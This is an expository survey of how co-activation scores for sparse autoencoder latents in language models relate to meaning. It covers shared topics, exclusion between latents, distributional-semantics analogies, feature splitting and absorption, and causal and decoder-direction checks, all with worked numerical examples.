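In both clusters, one latent's activation strength falls as the other's rises, so neither the joint counts nor the strengths can distinguish a mixture from an ambiguity. Telling them apart requires reading the text, where "many of" has a definite meaning between "some of" and "all of", while an ambiguous "how" has two possible meanings.

The model's predictions might provide a better test. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations on "how" can't depend on the words that follow. If joint firing reflects uncertainty, the model should split its predicted probability between continuations that fit a question and ones that fit a statement.

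Dictionary size may also help distinguish mixtures from clusters that reflect ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues expect mixtures to become rarer in larger dictionaries, because each combination could have its own latent. Clusters that reflect ambiguity might instead grow, as more of a word's meanings get separate latents. They leave this to future work. They chose their examples by looking for clusters they could interpret, so the examples don't show how common either kind is.

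### Shared topics and formats

Suppose computer code makes up 10% of a million-token corpus. Two latents each fire on a random 1% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never fire on anything else.

| Text | Tokens | Firings of each latent | Joint count | Expected joint count | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Code only | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

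As with the recipe latents, the excess over chance comes entirely from the shared topic. More generally, let the topic make up a share $c$ of the corpus, and let the latents fire on shares $p$ and $q$ of its tokens. Then

$$\text{lift} = \frac{cpq}{(cp)(cq)} = \frac{1}{c}$$

The rarer the topic, the higher the lift. How often the latents fire within the topic makes no difference.

Counting by block instead of by token makes the two code latents look much more closely connected. If each block of 256 tokens is either all code or has no code, each latent fires in most code blocks and in no others. Their Jaccard overlap then rises from 0.005 by token to 0.86 by block, and their phi coefficient by block is 0.92. A researcher who saw only the block counts could easily mistake the two latents for duplicates.

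A shared format also makes features fire together. Another of Clarke and colleagues' clusters in GPT-2 small consists of five latents that fire mainly in the string of characters at the end of social media links. Most respond to different positions in the string, and one responds to lower-case letters.

### Conditioning on the topic

To remove the effect of topic, a researcher can label each document with a topic $t$, make a separate two-by-two table for each topic, and add up the expected joint counts:

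$$E = \sum_t \frac{n_i^{(t)}\, n_j^{(t)}}{N^{(t)}}$$

This formula gives the two code latents an expected joint count of 10, which matches their actual count. Conditioning can also reverse a result. If they had fired together only 5 times, their lift would be 5 in the whole corpus but 0.5 within code, which suggests that within code each is less likely to fire when the other does.

Bhalla and colleagues propose a method that needs no topic labels. They want to separate latents that jointly represent one concept from latents whose concepts merely appear together in the data. They set $s_i$ to 1 when latent $i$ fires and to −1 when it doesn't, then model the probability of each overall pattern of firing as

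$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

This is the Ising model from physics. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the connection that remains between two latents after controlling for all the others. If the dictionary contained only the two code latents, their $J$ would be a quarter of their log odds ratio, or about 0.58. If a third latent fired on every code token and nowhere else, it would explain the whole connection, and their $J$ would be zero. The method can therefore remove the effect of a topic only if other latents represent that topic.

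Bhalla and colleagues tested five scores on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising score and a simple conditional rate separated the three groups most clearly, while Pearson correlation and the cosine between decoder directions did not separate them. The conditional rate did well without taking other latents into account, so this small test doesn't show that a score needs to account for them.

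### Does a shared topic count as a relationship?

Whether a shared topic is a useful relation depends on what the researcher wants to know. It is a distraction in a search for duplicates, because the two code latents can't replace each other. But Li and colleagues were looking for shared topics when they found their code and mathematics group.

Another, more general argument for counting co-activation from a shared topic is that a latent that fires only in code is partly about code, even if it responds to one kind of bracket. It has more in common with another code latent than with a recipe latent, and conditioning on the topic discards this information. It is also unclear where conditioning should stop. A researcher could divide code by programming language, then by type of statement, leaving fewer connections at each step. The two latents for years would likewise lose their connection if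 we considered only years.

In some cases, latents with a shared subject also work together in the model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) linked latents in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of one prompt. In prompts about China's capital, one of the resulting groups concerned China. Switching this group off made the model name the capital of the wrong country. Its top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid, and its next choices were also European capitals.

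Correlations within one short prompt can also link unrelated latents. If two latents are both active on the word "China" and inactive elsewhere in the prompt, their correlation is 1, whatever they respond to in other text. Some groups that Deng and colleagues found for the word "beautiful" included latents labelled as about Scotland.

The overall lift depends on the mix of topics in the corpus, which is the main argument against relying on it. The same code latents have a lift of 10 when code makes up 10% of the text, but only 2 when it makes up half. Reporting the lift both overall and within topics would show how much of it comes from the topic.

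### The same latents on different topics

Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs on animal and family stories, and their results show how much a change of topic can affect scores based on activations. They used five SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a model that writes children's stories. The SAEs had 64 latents each and differed only in their random starting values. They compared every pair of SAEs on 768 stories about each topic using the energy-matching method described above, which gives a discrepancy between 0 and 2. Lower values mean that the two SAEs' latents have more similar activations.

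The average discrepancy was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories. The difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.030) had the same sign for all ten pairs of SAEs, and for all 190 pairs when the team used 20 SAEs. A simpler measure gave a similar result. On animal stories, 30.9% of latents had a counterpart with an activation similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 28.7% on family stories.

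Only 36% of the difference came from changes in how similarly the latents activate. The other 64% came from changes in how much energy each latent has, which affects its weight in the average. When the team left out the positions of words such as "dog" and "mother", 78% of the difference remained, so such words were not the main cause.

The result doesn't hold consistently in larger models. Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, using ten SAEs of 3,072 latents for each model. The confidence interval for the difference between topics included zero in all three.

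Co-activation can change even when the difference in discrepancy is near zero. In the five-SAE comparison for GPT-2 small at this size, changes in activation similarity raised the discrepancy on family stories by 0.0027, but changes in the latents' energy lowered it by 0.0029. With 6,144 latents, both changes raised the discrepancy, and all ten pairs of GPT-2 SAEs had a larger discrepancy on family stories. In TinyStories-33M, the effect of activation similarity was close to zero.

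## Why do features with closely related meanings sometimes never fire together?

The weekday cluster in GPT-2 small has one latent for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday". Bhalla and colleagues also found latents that respond to individual days in Llama-3.1-8B, across several SAE designs. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are very close in meaning, but no token is both, so their latents should never fire on the same token. A Monday latent would then have a Jaccard overlap of 0 with a Tuesday latent, the same as with an unrelated latent such as one for saffron. The phi coefficient doesn't help, because it is barely below 0 when two rare features never fire together.

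Some of these zero co-activation counts come from language, since two words can't occupy the same position in a text. Others come from the way an SAE divides a concept into features. Linguists faced the first problem long before SAEs existed.

### The distributional hypothesis

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed studying meaning through the contexts in which words occur. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, quote his claim that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the sum of all its contexts. In his example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost identical contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. The modern version, called the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar contexts have similar meanings.

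*The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) uses terms from structuralist linguistics to describe two ways words can share contexts. Words have a syntagmatic relation if they occur together, like "wolf" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry". They have a paradigmatic relation if they can replace each other, like "hungry" and "thirsty" in the same sentence. Choosing one for that position excludes the other. "Monday" and "Tuesday" also have this relation because either could complete "the shop opens on".

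Sahlgren argues that the two relations require different counts. To find syntagmatic relations, a researcher records which stretches of text contain each word and looks for words that appear in the same stretches. To find paradigmatic relations, the researcher records each word's neighbours and looks for words with the same neighbours. Sahlgren tried both on "knife" in a corpus of ten million words. Counting by sections of about 150 words gave "cut", "blade" and "spoon", as well as "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. Comparing the two nearest words on each side gave "hammer", "shovel", "pencil", "hat" and "spoon".

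A feature's firing record is like a list of the stretches of text that contain a word. Correlation, Jaccard overlap and top-$k$ overlap compare these records directly. So although they measure whether two features "share contexts", they are suited to syntagmatic relations, which hold between words that occur together. By Sahlgren's argument, Monday and Tuesday should therefore get a low score.

### Direct co-occurrence and shared neighbours

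Linguists call direct co-occurrence a first-order statistic and the comparison of neighbours a second-order one. Rapp (2002), in *The Computation of Word Associations*, tested both against human answers, using 100 million words of British English.

For the second-order test, Rapp removed words such as "the" and "of", counted each remaining word's immediate neighbours and compared the resulting lists. The program then answered 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from an English test for foreign students and got 69% right, compared with 64.5% for the average test taker.

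For the first-order test, Rapp looked for words that occurred within 20 words of each other more often than expected by chance. The program used these to guess what people say when they hear a given word. Its top guess matched the most common human answer for 27 of 100 words, compared with 28 for the average person.

The top five results for "blue" show the difference:

| Method | Words most related to "blue" |
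|---|---|
| Direct co-occurrence | red, eyes, sky, white, green |
| Shared neighbours | red, green, grey, yellow, white |

The first-order list contains both relations, because writers often mention several colours within 20 words. Rapp suggested removing from it the words that also appear in the second-order list, which would leave "eyes" and "sky", but did not test this systematically.

Latents for Monday and Tuesday should also fire together often if we count co-activations by block of text, since timetables and news reports mention several days. Counting over a wider context is therefore the simplest way to detect that they are related, although it also connects latents that share only a topic.

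### Second-order models can find both relations

Lapesa, Evert and Schulte im Walde (2014), in *Contrasting Syntagmatic and Paradigmatic Relations*, dispute the idea that second-order statistics are poor at finding syntagmatic relations. They tested 537,600 combinations of settings for second-order models. In each test item, a model had to choose which of two words was related to a target word, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of one combination that worked well for all the relations:

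| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | frigid, cold | 96.3% |
| Opposites | hot, cold | 99.2% |
| Members of one category | table, chair | 98.7% |
| Parts of a phrase, in order | help, wanted | 91.7% |
| Parts of a phrase, reversed | wanted, help | 95.5% |
| Events and their participants | trial, judge | 91.3% |

The last three relations are syntagmatic. Second-order models can find them because two words that occur close together also share most of their surrounding text, if the window is wide enough. In models that used the full neighbour counts, a window of one word on each side worked best for paradigmatic relations. Phrases needed a window of about four words, and events needed about eight.

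Lapesa and colleagues' result means that a high second-order score alone can't show how two words are related. They didn't test first-order models, so the result isn't evidence against using first-order counts for syntagmatic relations. Their task was only to detect whether two words were related, and they leave the harder problem of distinguishing synonyms from opposites to other work.

Opposites are hard to classify strictly because they can replace each other but also occur together, as in "short and long". In Lapesa and colleagues' tests, opposites benefited from wider context windows than synonyms did, much like the syntagmatic pairs (words that tend to occur together).

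### Where features differ from words

Two features, like two words, can be closely related without ever occurring together. Synonyms rarely occur together because a position in a text holds only one word, and a writer who has chosen "oculist" has no need for "eye-doctor" in the same place. But dozens of latents can fire on one token, so two latents that detect the same concept should normally both fire.

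"Neighbour" also means something different for latents than for words. A word's neighbours are at other positions in the text, while the latents that fire alongside a given latent can describe the same token. Two latents with the same neighbours respond to the same kind of token, but this doesn't mean that one could be swapped for the other the way a writer swaps words, because a latent's activation is computed from the text.

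The latents an SAE learns depend on its dictionary size and random starting values, whereas speakers of a language largely share a vocabulary. A pair of latents that never fires together in one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

### Second-order similarity for features

To apply the second-order idea to features, a researcher first makes a co-activation matrix, a table whose entry $C_{ik}$ is the number of contexts in which features $i$ and $k$ both fire. The row for feature $i$ then lists how often it fires with every other feature. Second-order similarity is the cosine between two rows, leaving out the columns for the pair itself:

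$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k \ne i,j} C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \ne i,j} C_{ik}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k \ne i,j} C_{jk}^2}}$$

Suppose that latents for Monday, Tuesday and saffron each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, and that no two of them ever fire together. The table shows how often they fire with three other latents, whose total firings are in brackets:

| | Day names (5,000) | Scheduled events (10,000) | Ingredients (10,000) |
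|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 500 | 300 | 10 |
| **Tuesday** | 400 | 300 | 10 |
| **Saffron** | 5 | 10 | 800 |

All three pairs have a Jaccard overlap of 0. The second-order similarity is 0.99 for Monday and Tuesday but only 0.03 for Monday and saffron.

Leaving out the pair's own columns matters because including them would lower the similarity between the Monday and Tuesday latents from 0.99 to 0.22. A feature always fires with itself, so the Monday column would contain 1,000 in Monday's row and 0 in Tuesday's. The drop would reflect only that the two latents never fire together, which the direct score already shows.

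### Frequent features dominate the rows

A dense latent that fires on 60% of all tokens, including 600 of the 1,000 on which each other latent fires, has no special connection with any of the others, but its count is among the largest in every row. Adding one raises the similarity between Monday and saffron from 0.03 to 0.45. With ten such latents, it would be 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues also note that latents which fire on almost everything dominate raw co-activation counts.

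The usual solution is to replace each count with a measure of how far it exceeds the count expected by chance, such as the logarithm of the lift. The dense latent fires with Monday exactly as often as expected by chance, so its entry becomes 0.

| Pair | Jaccard | Second-order, raw counts | With one dense latent | With log lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
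| Monday and saffron | 0 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0 |

The logarithm is negative when two features fire together less often than chance predicts, and negative infinity when they never do. Lapesa and colleagues avoid this by setting negative values to zero. They found that every kind of reweighting they recommend works better than raw frequency, and that measures based on significance tests work somewhat better than those based on lift, probably because lift gives high scores to rare coincidences.

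### Exclusion as a sign of a relationship

Reweighting that sets negative values to zero discards information about features that fire together less often than chance would predict. For rare features, this loses little across the whole corpus, where we would expect the Monday and Tuesday latents to fire together only once by chance. But among the 5,000 tokens on which the day-name latent fires, Monday fires on 500 and Tuesday on 400, so they would fire together about 40 times if they were independent. A count of zero among these tokens is overwhelming evidence that the two exclude each other.

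Bhalla and colleagues make use of such exclusion. They study concepts whose values form a continuous range or a cycle, such as temperatures or days of the week, and distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent them:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents fires for every value, and their relative strengths show which value it is. The latents have positive connections with each other.
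- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own part of the range, with almost no overlap. The connections are strongly negative.
- **Dilution:** many partly redundant latents overlap, which gives a mixture of positive and negative connections.

The Ising model described earlier estimates the connection between two latents after accounting for the other latents. Bhalla and colleagues group latents that have strong connections, whether positive or negative, so latents that exclude each other can end up in the same group. On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered known groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, about uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

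They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the connections less clear. Exclusion is also useful only when the two latents would otherwise have had many chances to fire together. The Monday and saffron latents never fire together either, but that is unsurprising because they would rarely have had the chance.

### Using nearby words as the neighbours

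We can also compare features by the words that appear near their activations. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) build a graph for each latent from the tokens that occur most often near its strong activations. They link tokens that occur close together, then compare the graphs' structure. This method is closer to what linguists do, and it can match two latents that never fire on the same token.

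The method's clusters of GPT-2 small latents include punctuation, particular languages or scripts, and code-like templates. The method scored 0.516 on a measure of how consistently clusters contain alphabetic text, while clustering by decoder direction scored 0. The test was a proof of concept on artificial text from mixed subjects. The clusters mostly reflect the form of the text, so they don't show that the method would group a Monday feature with a Tuesday feature.

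### Feature splitting

Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire together, whichever SAE we use. In other cases, the SAE itself keeps latents with a shared meaning from firing together. For example, a larger dictionary may split a broad latent into several narrower ones.

Sahlgren contrasts French, which uses "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, with English, which has separate words, "sheep" and "mutton". Similarly, a small feature dictionary may use one feature for meanings that a larger dictionary splits between separate features.

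The similarity between a broad latent and one of its parts is the square root of the part's share of the squared activation. Suvorikova and colleagues derive this from an idealised split in which the broad latent has activation $z$, and part $i$ has the same activation on its own separate set of inputs $A_i$ and zero activation elsewhere. The average of $z^2$ over all inputs is $m$, and inputs in $A_i$ contribute $m_i$ to this average.

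1. The product of the broad latent and part $i$ is $z^2$ on $A_i$ and zero elsewhere, so its average is $m_i$.
2. The average squared activation is $m$ for the broad latent and $m_i$ for the part.
3. The uncentred similarity is therefore

$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

With ten equal parts, $m_i/m$ is 0.1 and the similarity is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. Two different parts are never active on the same input, so the product of their activations is always zero, and their similarity is therefore zero too. All the latents in this model write in the same direction, so comparing decoder directions would make the parts look identical.

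| Number of equal parts | Similarity of each part to the broad latent | Similarity between parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |

If a latent split into ten equal parts, a search with a cut-off of 0.5 would list the original latent as missing and the ten parts as new, even though the parts together do exactly what the original did.

Researchers can also use the broad latent to detect that the parts are related. They run both dictionaries on the same text and use the smaller dictionary's latents as the columns of the co-activation matrix. If the broad latent is the only one in the smaller dictionary that fires with the parts, any two parts have a second-order similarity of 1.

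Splitting in real SAEs is less clean. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and found that most of the concepts they studied were spread over partly overlapping latents, so dilution was more common than shattering. O'Neill and colleagues matched latents in larger SAEs to the latents in smaller ones with the nearest decoder directions. Many of the new latents fired on some, but not all, of the same abstracts as their match, as we would expect after a split. Others had little in common with their match in meaning or firing, which suggests that the smaller SAE had missed the concept.

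### Absorption

Unlike splitting, which replaces a broad latent, absorption keeps the broad latent but stops it from firing on some inputs where it should. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with L and another for "London". Both should fire on "London", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "begins with L" direction to the London latent's output. The general latent then doesn't fire on "London".

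Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied first-letter latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. They first checked whether a letter had split across several latents by training a classifier to recognise the letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than a set amount. The second latent made a clear difference for L but hardly any for N. They then measured how often absorption occurred for each letter, and found more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token.

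Complete absorption reverses the pattern that usually identifies a general concept and its special case, because the general latent fires on none of the specific latent's tokens instead of all of them. Suvorikova and colleagues model this by comparing an SAE that keeps the two concepts separate with one in which the specific latent has absorbed the general one. They assume that the two original activations are proportional wherever both occur. If $\varphi$ is the share of the general latent's total squared activation that falls on the specific concept's tokens, the similarities between the two SAEs' latents are:

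| | General latent with gaps | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| **Original general latent** | $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
| **Original specific latent** | 0 | 1 |

If $\varphi$ is 0.2, the general latent still has a similarity of 0.89 to its counterpart, so the gaps are easy to overlook. The similarity between the general and specific latents changes much more, from 0.45 in the SAE that keeps them separate to 0 in the other, although the model and the text are the same.

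When a specific latent absorbs a general one, the two stop firing together, but their decoder directions can still show that they are related. If the two directions were perpendicular and equally strong before absorption, the absorbing latent's new direction is their sum, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent's direction. A pair of latents is therefore a good candidate for absorption if their directions are clearly aligned, they never fire together, and one's label implies the other's.

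Absorption can also weaken second-order similarity. In the earlier example, the Monday and Tuesday latents are similar largely because both fire with the day-name latent. If both absorbed it completely, their co-activation counts with it would drop to zero, and their similarity would depend on the other latents they fire with, such as the one for scheduled events.

### The sparsity penalty

SAE training favours explanations that use few latents or small activations, which can keep two similar latents from firing together. For example, if two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.9 and an activation vector of length 1 lies exactly halfway between them, one latent with an activation of 0.975 accounts for 95% of the vector's squared length. Adding the second latent can recover only the remaining 5%.

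In an SAE that allows a fixed number of active latents, activating the second latent would displace another that would probably be more useful. If training instead penalises the total size of the activations, the penalty is a much weaker deterrent to activating both. Reconstructing the vector perfectly with both latents requires an activation of 0.513 from each, so the total rises only from 0.975 to 1.026.

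A penalty on total activation has a larger effect on concepts with perpendicular directions. If two such concepts are each present at strength 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2, but a single latent for the combination needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This reduction encourages absorption, because the general concept is always present when the specific one is.

### Matching-pursuit SAEs

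A standard SAE calculates each latent's activation from the original vector, without first subtracting the other latents' contributions. If its encoder just took the dot product of the halfway vector with each latent's direction, both latents would have an activation of 0.975 and the reconstruction would be 1.9 times as long as the original. Training has to adjust the encoder's weights to prevent this.

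The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* avoids the problem by choosing latents one at a time, a method called matching pursuit:

1. Find the decoder direction that best matches the vector.
2. Set that latent's activation to the strength of the match.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the vector.
4. Repeat with what remains, for a fixed number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. In the example with the halfway vector, choosing one latent reduces the other's match from 0.975 to 0.097. Almost any latent that explains a different part of the vector will now be chosen before that other latent.

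The study used SAEs trained on image models to measure how much latents' directions overlap, both across whole dictionaries and among latents that fire together. The matching-pursuit dictionaries had more overlap as a whole than standard ones, but less among latents active on the same input. Standard SAEs often activated overlapping latents together, so the sparsity penalty discourages similar latents from firing at once but doesn't prevent it.

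The same study compared SAE designs on artificial data with 20 known concepts. Eleven were parents, three of which had three children each. When the concepts' directions overlapped little, two standard designs absorbed parents into their children. A third design, built to learn hierarchies, avoided absorption but pushed the directions of sibling concepts apart. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings, though it also failed when siblings overlapped heavily.

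In a matching-pursuit SAE, selecting a latent subtracts its contribution from the vector, so another latent with a closely aligned direction is unlikely to fire even if its concept is present. For such a pair, a low joint count doesn't show that the concepts exclude each other. To test that, a researcher could compare the original vector with both directions or check the text for both concepts.

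## Do the scores agree with independent evidence of relatedness?

A co-activation score compares only the firing records of two latents. To find out whether a high score reflects a deeper connection, researchers can check it against evidence that doesn't come from counting joint firings, such as the directions the latents write, the effect of removing them, or a reader's opinion of what they mean.

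### Grouping latents by firing and by direction

If latents that fire together also have similar decoder directions, then when they fire is evidence of what they write into the model. We should expect some agreement, because an SAE latent's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, point in roughly the same direction as its decoder weights. Zhang and Wang measured typical angles of 24 to 50 degrees between the two.

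Li and colleagues looked for this agreement in the SAE that gave them the group for code and mathematics. It has about 16,000 latents, of which 41 are active on an average token, and reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection, and the context was again a block of 256 tokens. The test had four steps:

1. Score every pair of latents by how often they fire in the same block. The team tried Jaccard, Dice, the overlap coefficient, phi and the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks where both latents fire or both are silent.
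2. Group the latents by these scores with spectral clustering, a method that looks for groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them.
3. Group the same latents again by the cosine between their decoder directions, and measure how well the two groupings match. The measure, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
4. Train a classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's co-activation group from its decoder direction, then test it on the other 20%.

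All five scores found the code and mathematics group, but phi gave the best results in both steps 3 and 4. One likely reason is that phi corrects for chance, which matters more when counting by block.

For a baseline, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups in step 3 and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in step 4. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, respectively.

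The team also compared the groups with the Pile's source labels for each document. With three groups, one was the most active on code and mathematics, another on chat and parliamentary debates, and the third on scientific papers. This check is partly circular, because the method groups latents that fire in the same documents.

### How strong is a match of 954 standard deviations?

These figures make it very unlikely that the match is a coincidence, but they don't show that the match is close. The standard deviation here measures how much the result varies between random shuffles. With 16,000 latents, it varies very little, so even a weak match is many standard deviations from the baseline.

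Suppose each method splits 16,384 latents into two equal halves. If the splits are unrelated, their mutual information has a standard deviation of about $1/(\sqrt{2}\,N)$, where $N$ is the number of latents, or 0.000043. A result 954 standard deviations above the baseline is then about 0.041, while identical splits would give $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The adjusted mutual information is therefore only 0.06. The two methods would agree on about 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance.

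The figure also depends on the number of groups and latents. With ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of 0.16. If the dictionary were four times as large, the same 64% agreement between halves would be about 3,800 standard deviations from chance.

The classifier's 74 standard deviations have the same problem. If its accuracy on random directions varied by 0.2 percentage points between runs, 74 standard deviations would be an improvement of about 15 points. Li and colleagues show the effect sizes only in graphs, so the figures in their text could reflect anything from a weak match to a fairly strong one.

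Latents with similar directions also tended to have a higher phi than random pairs, but the difference was smaller at layer 0 than at layer 12.

### Firing patterns of aligned latents

Zhang and Wang report effect sizes for a related comparison, which counts firings by token. They used pairs of latents from five collections of SAEs in which each latent fired at least 20 times. They matched pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with pairs from the same SAE that had a cosine below 0.3 and similar firing counts.

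| Firing pattern | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One firing set lies mostly inside the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |

Pairs with aligned directions were 13 times as likely as the other pairs to have nearly the same firing set. The two groups had similar firing counts, so differences in frequency are unlikely to explain this. But the agreement is far from complete, because more than a fifth of the aligned pairs fired at largely separate positions.

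The mathematics of SAEs doesn't guarantee even this much agreement. Suvorikova and colleagues use the two constructions described earlier to prove that the cosine between two latents' directions can be 1 while their activation similarity is 0, or the other way round.

Both constructions reconstruct the model's activity perfectly, so improving an SAE's reconstruction won't necessarily make the two measures agree more closely. The agreement in the table depends on how SAEs turn out in practice, and could be stronger or weaker for another SAE design.

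### Removing a latent from the previous layer

A second check is whether one latent helps cause the other's activation. If it does, removing the first should change the second's activation. Balcells and colleagues used this test on latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small to evaluate Pearson correlation, Jaccard overlap and two conditional rates they call sufficiency and necessity.

They divided each score into ten ranges and drew ten random pairs of latents from each range for every two adjacent layers, about 1,100 pairs per score in total. For each pair, they set the earlier latent's activation to zero and rebuilt the residual stream from the other latents, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it would not affect the result. They then ran the next layer and recorded the average change in the later latent's activation.

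The average causal effect rose with all four scores, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard. Balcells and colleagues call the correlation with causal effect weak even for Pearson. They conclude that their links between latents often point to causal relationships but are primarily correlational.

The test may understate some causal relationships. Balcells and colleagues note that if two earlier latents can each activate a later one, removing either seems to have no effect because the other still activates it. They also measured effects in raw activation units. If removing an earlier latent completely silences a later one, the effect is 2 if the later latent usually fires at strength 2 and 50 if it usually fires at 50, even though the Pearson correlation could be the same in both cases.

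A large effect can also arise because the residual stream carries information forward unchanged. A later latent may respond to the same vector that the earlier one represented, so removing that vector stops the later latent from activating even if the layer between them does nothing with it.

### Groups of latents from a few prompts

Deng and colleagues tested whole groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B. A typical prompt names three countries with their capitals, then leaves a sentence about a fourth country's capital unfinished. It is only 29 words long. They found the groups as follows:

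1. At each layer, select any latent that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
2. Link selected latents in adjacent layers by the correlation rule described earlier, with its cut-off of 0.9.
3. Discard latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because they respond to many unrelated contexts. Each set of latents that remain connected is a group.
4. Remove each group in turn and measure how much the model's predictions change.

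Usually only two or three groups had a much larger effect than the others, so a strong correlation within a prompt did not by itself mean a group was important to the answer.

The team then tried to change the model's answers by removing one group and amplifying another. When they asked about the language of China but replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, the model's top answer was "English", with a probability of 71%. They could also change the relation, for example from a country's language to its capital. The test questions were worded differently from the original prompts and contained no worked examples, so the groups did not depend on one sentence pattern.

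| What the team changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, such as China to Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as language to capital | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The method worked well for countries and translations but poorly for verbs. Switching the relation to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked, although switching it to the verb's first letter worked 81% of the time.

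Co-activation therefore seems to be a good way to find candidate groups for some kinds of knowledge. The success rates are weaker evidence about the correlation itself, because the team chose groups that had already shown a large effect. For translations and verbs, they also had to combine several groups, because single groups did not change the answers predictably. Deng and colleagues report that their groups capture concepts and relations more completely than single latents do. Comparing these groups with equally large sets of uncorrelated latents active on the same prompt would show how much the co-activation step contributes.

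### Co-activation as a limit on causal similarity

Researchers can test whether two latents in the same layer are related by removing each in turn and checking whether the model's output changes in the same way. They can't remove one and measure its effect on the other, because latents in the same layer can't activate each other. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, co-activation sets an upper limit on how similar the two changes in output can be.

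Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activations $x$ into the output. Removing latent $i$ changes the output by

$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x)$$

The causal similarity of two latents is the average product of their changes, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{E[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{E\|e_i\|^2\; E\|e_j\|^2}}$$

where $E$ is the average over all inputs. The derivation has three steps:

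1. For a small change, $F$ is approximately linear, so $e_i \approx -f_i\,J d_i$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes with each entry of $x$.
2. Suppose $J$ is the same for every input. The top of the fraction becomes $E[f_i f_j]\,(Jd_i \cdot Jd_j)$, and the bottom becomes $\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f_j^2]}\;\|Jd_i\|\,\|Jd_j\|$.
3. The fraction therefore splits into two factors:

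$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{E[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f_j^2]}}}_{\text{activation similarity}} \times \cos(Jd_i,\, Jd_j)$$

The first factor, the activation similarity, is the uncentred version of Pearson correlation. The second is the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. A cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the causal similarity can't exceed the activation similarity in magnitude. If two latents have an activation similarity of 0.3 and their transformed directions have a cosine of 0.9, their causal similarity is 0.27.

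Knowing the original decoder directions gives no such limit, because $J$ can change the angle between them. The table shows some extreme cases:

| Pair of latents | Cosine of directions | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, identical activations, same effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular directions, identical activations, perpendicular effects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
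| Nearly parallel directions, identical activations, opposite effects | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

The last case occurs if the output depends only on the small component in which the two directions differ, and not on the large component they share. High co-activation therefore does not guarantee any degree of causal similarity.

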